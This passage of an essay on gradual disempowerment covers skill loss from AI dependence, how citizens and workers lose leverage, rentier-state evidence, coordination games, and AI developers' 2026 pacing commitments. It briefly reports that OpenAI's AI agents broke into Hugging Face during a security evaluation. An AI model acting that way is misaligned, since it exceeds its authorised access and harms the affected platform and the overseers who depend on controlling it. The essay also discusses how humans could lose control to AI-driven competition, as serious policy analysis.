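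The evidence for this is promising but thin. The tutoring version in Turkey avoided the harm but did not improve exam results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later worked better independently, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors. In a five-month programming course at 10 Taipei high schools, described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, an algorithm chose each pupil's next exercise partly from their exchanges with an AI tutor. These pupils scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam than those who received a fixed sequence. This result supports choosing exercises more carefully, but it doesn't show that pupils learn better with AI than without it.

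Users may not choose the version of an assistant that teaches them most. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of participants who had an assistant said they used it mainly to get answers. An employer who pays for finished work also has a reason to prefer quick answers, especially if a trained worker might leave for a competitor.

### When individuals can recover but society can't

A person who has lost a skill can often practise it again. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls renewed practice the most straightforward remedy in principle, and adds that such losses are easy to detect because the person once did better. A society can lose a skill even if no individual forgets it. In the invented country, this happens when the last experienced caseworker retires.

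If thousands of caseworkers forgot how to assess a claim, a country could still undo its dependence on AI as long as a few hundred had stayed in practice and could teach the rest. Average skill, which most of the experiments measure, is therefore a poor guide to whether a society can undo its dependence. The number of people still able to teach, and the number of beginners they are teaching, would be more informative.

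Some figures suggest that firms are training fewer beginners. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites American payroll data on people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. By June 2026, their employment was 19% below the level it would have reached if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The cause is still disputed, and the European Central Bank attributes most of the weakness in the euro area to a slower economy. Firms can also resist the trend. IBM said it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure its future senior staff.

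Beginners have traditionally learned by doing routine tasks, many of which AI now does. Catrinescu argues that firms will have to train juniors on the difficult work that AI can't yet do, or stop producing experts of their own. In a simulated firm that doesn't adapt, the shortage of senior staff has no effect on output until 2032. The firm then loses 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The dates depend on the model's assumptions, but the delay is realistic, because a firm that stops hiring beginners today won't run short of experts until its current ones start to retire.

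The United States government has had to recover a skill lost in this way. Around 1989, it stopped making a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. It made the material again only after years of delay and after spending tens of millions of dollars. The loss was reversible because the government badly wanted the material and could pay for it.

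Reversing a society's dependence on AI takes power and motive more than skill. Somebody must have the authority to order it, there must be money to run two systems at once, and enough people must still want the old arrangement and have the leverage to insist on it. A country could lack all of these even if it had many capable caseworkers.

Keeping some people in practice is cheaper than starting again. The invented country could pay 100 of its original 900 caseworkers (11%) to keep deciding a random sample of claims without software, and to train replacements as they retire. Rebuilding the full service would then still take six years, however long the country had relied on AI. Comparing these caseworkers' decisions with the software's would also help show whether the country had a reason to rebuild the service.

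## Would people still have the leverage to force a correction?

People who notice a harm still have to get it stopped, often by someone who profits from it. The third premise of the optimistic case is that they will still be able to. Rulers and employers have often made concessions because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate. Refusing gives people less leverage as AI becomes able to do more of this work.

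### Why elites gave away votes

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time to people with more reason to tax the rich. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that a parliament of the rich extended the vote mainly to prevent a revolution.

A frightened elite could have offered money instead of the vote, but people had no reason to believe that the payments would continue once the elite was no longer afraid. Suppose a revolution would be worth 9 units a year to the poor, after counting the damage it did, and the rich can afford to hand over 15 units in any one year. If the poor are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of five, they can expect 15 units in that year and nothing in the other four, an average of 3. Since 3 is less than 9, they would do better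 to revolt while they can. The vote lets them collect 15 units every year, so it prevents a revolution that a promise of money would not.

If the poor could revolt in four years out of five, the payments would average 12 units and the elite could keep its monopoly on voting. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state. They later corrected the proposition behind this result, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses, so the general idea deserves more trust than the exact condition. They also accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class helped extend the vote, especially to women.

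Nobody can measure an elite's fear of revolution directly, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in neighbouring countries as a substitute, on the theory that they alarm governments and encourage rebels. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event raised the odds of a voting reform in a neighbouring country by 75%. Some unmeasured cause could explain this, but it would have to be at least 2.5 times as strong as the factors they controlled for, such as income, education and war.

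### States that live on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to modern governments. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs some of them to serve as police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Even a totalitarian government depends on people in this way. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. It might also use AI surveillance to break up protests before they grew.

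In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that seems to harm many countries rich in oil or minerals. They argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because people bring in money or can threaten those institutions' power. Parents may always want human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer needs skilled workers has less reason to pay for schools.

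Drago and Laine also propose checking whether the curse is taking hold by looking at where governments get their money. By this measure, most rich countries still depend heavily on workers. In 2022, income taxes and social security contributions supplied nearly half of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while corporate taxes supplied only 11.5%. By comparison, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

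Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds, could make people more dependent on the state just as the state needs them less. A government that pays most people's income gains leverage over them because it can threaten to stop paying.

### How a gradual change can remove leverage suddenly

Suppose the caseworkers in the invented country threaten to strike unless the government guarantees that a person will hear every appeal. A strike would cost the government 60 units and the guarantee would cost 20, so the government gives in. If AI can cover a share *a* of the caseworkers' work during a strike, the cost of the strike falls to

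*60(1 − a).*

The government gives in only if this is more than 20, so the threat fails once *a* passes two thirds. In the table, AI's share of the work starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points a year.

| Year | Share AI can cover | Cost of a strike | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | Agrees |
| 6 | 30% | 42 | Agrees |
| 12 | 60% | 24 | Agrees |
| 13 | 65% | 21 | Agrees |
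| 14 | 70% | 18 | Refuses |

The caseworkers' threats succeed for thirteen years and fail in year 14, even though AI improves no faster that year than in any other. Their earlier successes would have given them little warning.

The example leaves out several things that matter in real disputes. The caseworkers could ask for less, and they could still win a cheaper reform costing 10 units until AI covered 83% of the work, so their gains might shrink gradually. The government also can't be sure how well the software would cope until a strike happens, and the strikers may run out of money first.

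The cost of the reform can change too. If it rose to 30 units because the guarantee threatened a profitable industry, the threat would stop working once AI covered 50%. If AI made the country so rich that the reform felt like it cost only 5 units, the threat would work until AI covered about 92%. This is a serious objection to pessimism about leverage, because a rich government may grant cheap requests even to people who have little power to hurt it.

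The formula also assumes that if AI covers half the work during a strike, it prevents half the damage. But if every payment needs an official's signature, a strike by the few remaining officials stops all payments, even if AI does 95% of the work. Automation could then increase a small group's leverage for a while, although its members might use that leverage only for themselves.

People who expect to lose their leverage should also use it early, and ask for something that will last without it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the vote was more valuable than a payment because it would outlast the leverage that won it. In year 5, the caseworkers would do better to demand a law with its own enforcement body than a yearly promise that they would still have to defend in year 14.

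### Oil and democracy

Rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources rather than taxes, offer the nearest thing to a test of the intelligence curse. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and a democracy scale from 0 to 10. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of food and other crops did not lower scores. This fits the leverage argument, since farming employs many people and brings the state little easy revenue.

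Oil countries differ from others in many ways. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that the effect lost statistical significance in a test that controlled for fixed differences between countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used records going back to 1800, controlled for those differences, and found no resource curse.

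Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that each side was partly right. Oil had no clear effect on democracy before the 1970s. Since 1980, though, countries with little or no oil have become democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They think the change came when governments took over their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

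Most countries have no leading AI company to tax, so their governments could lose income tax as jobs disappeared and gain little revenue to replace it. These governments would still need their people's cooperation, but might have no money to meet the people's demands.

The oil evidence is also mostly about dictatorships surviving rather than democracies failing. In a later review, *Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. The effect on richer countries seems to be small. Ross's 2001 model predicts that a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund.

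Dictators with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. If so, people can have leverage without doing valuable work, but they need some other way to threaten their rulers.

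The evidence from oil gives fair support to the fear that AI revenue would entrench governments that already ignore their people, but much weaker support to the idea that it would destroy an established democracy. The comparison may understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

### Soldiers and the vote

Technology has changed governments' need for soldiers before. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, and precision weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth.

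Mass armies seem to have helped ordinary men win the vote. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined 47 occasions when countries gave the vote to more men, and found that conscription made this more likely, but only during a war. If rulers had mainly feared an armed uprising, the effect should have been strongest just after a war, when the soldiers came home. Ingesson and colleagues therefore think it was more of an exchange, in which men who had to risk their lives could expect a vote in return. Conscription had no detectable effect on other democratic reforms.

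Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away their votes. So people can keep a right after the bargain that helped them win it has ended. But both governments still needed these men as workers and taxpayers, so we can't infer from these cases what would happen if people lost every kind of leverage at once.

### Wages under the threat of automation

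Workers can lose bargaining power before their employers adopt any automation. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used American survey data to show that the threat alone lowers wages. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, perhaps because their members had more to lose. For the caseworkers, *a* would therefore depend on what the government believes AI could do, not on how much AI it already uses.

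Leduc and Liu (2024) built this threat into a model of the American economy and found that it helps explain why wages vary so little compared with unemployment. In *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), published by the San Francisco Fed, they concluded that automation had contributed substantially to the fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lists offshoring, falling union membership and contracts that stop people from joining a competitor as possible causes. This research concerns older technology, but it shows that workers can lose leverage while most still have jobs.

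### Rights that don't depend on work

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners, for example, can't go on strike, but since 2011 British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, and have broken the promise only once. Courts also enforce the rights of children and of people too ill to work. The Americans who voted down data centres in 2026 did so without withholding any labour.

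Taking the vote away from people is also harder than refusing to grant it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that voting rights are permanent. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that once people have votes and political parties, they are hard to exclude.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose their political influence along with their jobs. However, pensioners live in a society that still depends on human work. Their children pay taxes, and most workers support pensions partly because they hope to collect one. If hardly anyone worked, no large group of taxpayers would have this reason to protect everyone else.

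Votes also need people to enforce them. A president who ignores an election result needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Automated systems doing the same jobs might not refuse, depending on who controls them and what they are built to obey. Legal rights were never a complete protection, since elected governments have eroded democracy even without automation.

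### Would people own the machines?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that people would still have income if their wages ended, because by default people own the data centres and the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they do, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly add more computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners of capital could have AI invest it for them, so they wouldn't need to outsmart AI systems themselves.

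Kulveit replied beneath the essay that ordinary investors may struggle to own a fair share of an economy that is changing so fast. Property and taxes also depend on a state to enforce them, so people would rely even more on the state staying on their side. And people may not control money collected in their name. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

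Another commenter pointed out that British kings lost their power through force and threats, not slow, unnoticed drift. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up the rest of their power partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. This weakens the comparison with gradual disempowerment, but it supports the broader argument about leverage, because the kings' formal rights didn't protect them from people who could make credible threats.

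Davidson asked why people would depend on the state more than they do now, since it already protects everyone's property. One answer is that wages are a form of insurance. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing to live on. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

The ownership argument works well against the claim that all humans would become poor. It is less reassuring about the average person because, as Davidson recognises, only a small fraction of people would own much of the capital. The poorer half of American households hold only about 1% of the shares and mutual funds that households own. Small shareholders also have almost nothing to withhold, because somebody else will buy any shares they sell.

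Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision each year. This is probably the best remedy available, but it would need strong legal protection. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil fund since 1982, but in most years since 2016 its politicians have paid less than the formula in state law provides, even though residents can vote.

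### How much leverage have workers lost so far?

No statistic measures leverage directly, but several are related to it.

| Measure | Earlier | More recent |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share, US businesses | 63% (2000) | 54% (late 2025) |
| Labour share, world | 53.0% (2014) | 52.4% (2024) |
| US employees in a union | 20% (1983) | 10% (2025) |
| US strikes and lockouts of at least 1,000 workers | 424 (1974) | 31 (2024) |

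American workers have clearly lost bargaining power, but generative AI can't have caused most of the decline. The labour share had already fallen to 56% by 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Kulveit and colleagues used labour's share of the whole economy, which they described as stable at around 60%. The International Labour Organization's worldwide figure has hardly moved.

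Employment hasn't collapsed either. American unemployment is still low by historical standards in late 2026, and the International Labour Organization expected a global rate of about 5% for the year. The clearest warning sign is the shortfall in jobs for young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. They were just starting their careers, so they already had little leverage.

Unions have won protection from AI and automation where employers still needed their members. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and their new contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Programmers and customer service staff are more exposed to AI than dockworkers are, but few of them in the United States belong to a union.

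Even successful unions have mostly won contracts, which expire. The dockworkers' ban lasts until September 2030. If machines can do much more of the work by then, the union will have to defend the ban with a weaker threat to strike.

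## Why might a harm that everyone recognises go uncorrected?

People may recognise a harm, want it to stop and have the power to stop it, yet let it continue because each would lose by being the only one to stop. In the invented country, every region might regret dismissing its caseworkers, but none will rehire them while its neighbours have lower costs.

### Two kinds of standoff

Suppose two regions, North and South, each decide whether to keep their caseworkers or automate. In the table, the first number in each cell is North's payoff and the second is South's.

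| Prisoner's dilemma | South keeps caseworkers | South automates |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps caseworkers** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **North automates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South keeps its caseworkers, North gets 4 by automating and 3 by keeping its own. If South automates, North gets 1 by automating and nothing by keeping its caseworkers. So North automates regardless of what it expects South to do, and South reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A better report on the harm would not solve it, because both regions already know what they are losing.

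Now suppose that a region automating alone gets only 2, perhaps because its residents can see the better service next door and complain.

| Assurance game | South keeps caseworkers | South automates |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps caseworkers** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **North automates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

North still does better to automate if South does, but it now prefers to keep its caseworkers if South keeps its own. This is an assurance game. With these payoffs, North should keep its caseworkers if it thinks South is more than 50% likely to do the same. Credible evidence that South plans to keep its caseworkers could therefore be enough to fix the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence would only show North that it could gain by automating while South did not.

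The two tables differ only in what a region gets by automating alone. Anyone who argues that competition makes a harm impossible to correct should therefore explain why a region would gain so much by acting alone.

### A known danger and an unknown one

Fear of a shared disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Students could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

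If a group is about to contribute exactly 150 chips, a student who withholds an expensive one saves €1 but loses €15.05. Students therefore have a reason to contribute, so the group can keep cooperating.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. With the usual €0.05, the contributor gets back €0.20 for a chip that cost €1. The group gains €2 from that chip, so everyone would like the others to pay.

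The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, even when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and disaster was almost guaranteed. Barrett and Dannenberg think this helps explain why governments agree on climate targets and then do too little to meet them.

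The amount of uncertainty about the threshold also matters. With the payoffs above, a selfish player has reason to buy an expensive chip only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips. In a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, behaviour did change sharply around a dividing line of this kind. Research that narrows the estimate of where a danger begins can therefore make cooperation easier without changing anyone's values.

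This makes slow AI harms harder to correct, because nobody knows how much dependence on AI is too much, or even whether there is a definite point of no return. A later study of early warning signals, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, cites evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Harm that gets a little worse each year, with no threshold, may therefore be the hardest kind to organise against.

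Still, the students in the experiment were playing for a few euros, and they couldn't pass laws or refuse to trade with someone who contributed nothing. The experiment shows what happens when a group can rely only on its members' promises, and governments usually have more to rely on.

### Users who would pay to lose an app

Consumers can be stuck in the same way. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which American college students made choices involving real money. In the 2023 version, which had over 1,000 participants, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram, if everyone else kept using the apps. An economist would normally take this as proof that the apps make their users better off.

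The students were then offered a different choice, in which most people at their college would leave the app together. On average, users would pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. About 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed.

These answers are consistent. A student who quits the app while others stay misses the jokes and invitations they see, but if everyone quits, there is less to miss. The students would therefore pay to keep the app partly to avoid being left out, a problem the app itself creates.

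These students still want what they have lost, but they can't get it back by deleting their own accounts. Some uses of AI may work similarly. A job applicant may think that AI-written covering letters have made hiring worse and still use AI to write one, because the other applicants do.

We shouldn't read too much into the dollar figures, because college students have unusually dense social networks and paying for a month without TikTok is not the same as wanting it abolished. But the study shows that heavy use is poor evidence of consent, and that customers quitting individually may not correct a harm even when most of them are unhappy. A rule that applies to everyone can succeed in such cases. Australia, for example, barred children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025.

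### Must people give up control to compete?

The chance of correcting gradual disempowerment depends heavily on whether people who insist on staying in charge will lose to people who don't. Commenters on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues discussed this at length online.

One commenter, defending the paper, imagined two competing teams of humans and AI systems. Each week, both teams decide whether their humans stay in charge, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same thing, provided its humans are sure to stay in charge. The commenter predicted that Team A would survive but its humans would lose power. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a firm that gives its managers days to think will fall behind.

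A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. The critic argued that Team B could let AI make all its daily decisions and still reserve the right to decide how the profits are spent. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they would vote against giving it up. On this view, people don't need to coordinate to keep ultimate control, because keeping it is in their own interest whatever competitors do.

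The critic then worked through a winner-takes-all race between two AI companies, A and B. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If AI reliably does what its owners want, B gives up almost nothing by keeping humans in charge and wins nearly half the time. If it doesn't, B might spend an extra month on safety, with a 50% chance of solving the problem. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in 2 cases out of 6. The safety work succeeds in half of those, so B's humans win and keep control in 1 case out of 6.

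Even in the critic's own example, caution cuts B's chances to a third. The critic argued that B suffers this loss only once, and that the failure would be one of AI safety rather than gradual disempowerment. The defender expected the trade-off between safety and performance to continue, partly because checking that an AI system is safe may always be expensive.

Suppose two teams, A and B, start with equal resources, and B loses 10% of its resources once. B then has 47% of their combined resources, and keeps that share if both teams grow equally fast. If B instead falls behind A by 1% every week, its share drops to 37% after a year and about 7% after five. Human control can therefore survive competition for a long time if it causes only a small one-time loss, but even a small weekly loss adds up.

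The critic is probably right that *some* humans would keep control if AI were reliably obedient, since an owner can delegate a great deal without giving up ownership. It is less clear that owners would use this control freely. Another commenter replied that chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time serving the institutions they lead, whatever they prefer. The critic also admitted that the argument shouldn't reassure the typical person, and it is compatible with the small elite that Davidson expects.

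### AI developers in 2026

The companies building the most advanced AI are a current test of whether competitors who recognise a danger can hold back. They worry mainly about misuse and loss of control of AI systems rather than slow structural harm, but slower development would give society more time to deal with all three.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It has also proposed a joint pause if the leading companies take part and can prove that they have slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The reasoning, as summarised in an article from Fudan University, is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors and makes the world hardly any safer.

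A company in an assurance game would make this offer. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might make it too, if it expected others to refuse, because it wouldn't expect to have to keep its promise of restraint. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

Pressure to slow down grew in July, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for international work on tools to pace development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary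 slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). No incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

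The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was more sceptical. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), it estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thought this figure slightly too low. Most of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's research continues.

The group was more positive about waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table gives the group's median estimates, assuming the waits continue while AI takes over more of AI research.

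| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

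These figures are rough because they all come from one model of the future. But the response time in the hypothetical country was 10 years, so a few extra months would rarely determine whether the response came in time. Anthropic has shown that a company will make a limited sacrifice without waiting for its competitors, but not that a company would give up its lead.

### A limit that everyone can measure

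On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggested requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They proposed using perplexity as the measure, which is how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model.

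OpenAI had already published its own perplexity figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the figures would help competitors see where the company stood. This was a small but real disadvantage. In response, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures.

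*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains why perplexity alone would make a poor limit. Perplexity is easy to game, and it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. A cap on perplexity would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap would not prevent. Downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would work harder on whatever the cap didn't cover.

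A shared limit resembles the known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment because each company could check whether the others had crossed it. However, the students who knew the threshold cooperated because crossing it would cost them €15. A company that crossed an agreed perplexity limit wouldn't automatically lose anything, and the level that is actually dangerous could still be anywhere. The companies would have to add a penalty themselves or ask governments to impose one.

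### Do a few companies find it easier?

Davidson's reasons for optimism included the small number of leading developers and their repeated dealings with one another. Both help, and we can calculate how much with simple arithmetic.

In the assurance game, North needed to be more than 50% confident in South. Suppose five companies face the same payoffs, and holding back pays only if all five do it. Each company then needs more than 50% confidence that *all four* others will hold back. If their decisions are independent, it must be about 84% confident in each one. With 21 companies, the figure is about 97%. A small group can therefore cooperate despite much more distrust. Climate negotiators have tried to use this advantage. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) describes how some countries have made bilateral deals to encourage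 less motivated countries to act.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, repetition can sustain cooperation. If North automates while South holds back, North gains 1 that round (4 instead of 3). But if South then automates for good, North loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). North therefore gains nothing overall by automating first, as long as each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another.

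This calculation assumes that South notices cheating immediately. If North can cheat for three rounds before South finds out, the required chance of another round rises from 33% to 69%. Published perplexity figures and outside inspectors can shorten this delay, although a company could still hide progress that they don't measure.

A larger prize raises the required chance. If automating first were worth 10 instead of 4, the required chance would be 78%, even with immediate detection. AI companies might think they are in this position if they expect the first company to automate its own research to pull permanently ahead. Repeated dealings would then do little to restrain them at the point where restraint was most needed. Their belief about the prize is enough to make them race, though it may be wrong, since American companies have so far stayed within months of one another.

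Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which good practices attract employees and customers, and competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then take more interest. This probably works for safety research and other practices that cost little. Companies have less incentive to copy a competitor that gives up billions of dollars in sales, and Amodei himself wants legislation.

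Regulation can change the payoffs directly. In the first table, a fine of 2 for automating would reduce North's payoff from 4 to 2 if South holds back, and from 1 to −1 if South automates too. North would then keep its caseworkers whatever South did. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out. AI developers are easier to regulate than most industries because they are so few and depend on large, visible data centres.

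A national law can't bind foreign competitors, though. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, and opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland replies that making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. This seems right if the work does take that long. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but wouldn't limit what either country develops.

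The argument from small numbers also applies only to the companies that develop AI. Much slow structural harm would come from the millions of organisations that use it. They don't all meet, and a firm that stops hiring beginners can't know whether its competitors would train more of them if it did the same. A private agreement among these organisations is hopeless, so a correction would need a law or a change in what customers and workers will accept.

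## Can laws and institutions keep pace with AI?

Writing a law that binds millions of organisations takes years, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that two years earlier people knew AI mainly for looking things up and generating images. By December 2026, one term of the US Congress later, the leading models solved complex problems on their own and wrote their own code.

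### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was leaded petrol, which carmakers and refineries had designed their products around.

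Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough, but he didn't conclude that control was hopeless. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to look hard for signs of error. By that standard, the invented country's mistake was to lay off its caseworkers before it knew how well the claims software worked.

The American law professor Gary Marchant described a related difficulty, the "pacing problem", in 2011. Many laws are written as if technology stood still, so they go out of date. The legislatures, agencies and courts that should update them are also getting slower. Better knowledge would ease Collingridge's dilemma but wouldn't solve the pacing problem, because a government can know what to do and still take years to do it.

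### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The dates below come mostly from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Step | Date | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the final law | July 2024 | 3.2 |
| Bans on the worst practices apply | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4.3 |
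| Most other rules apply | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6.6 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7.3 |

The EU started work on its AI law early but still faced Collingridge's dilemma. Lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, while they were already negotiating the law.

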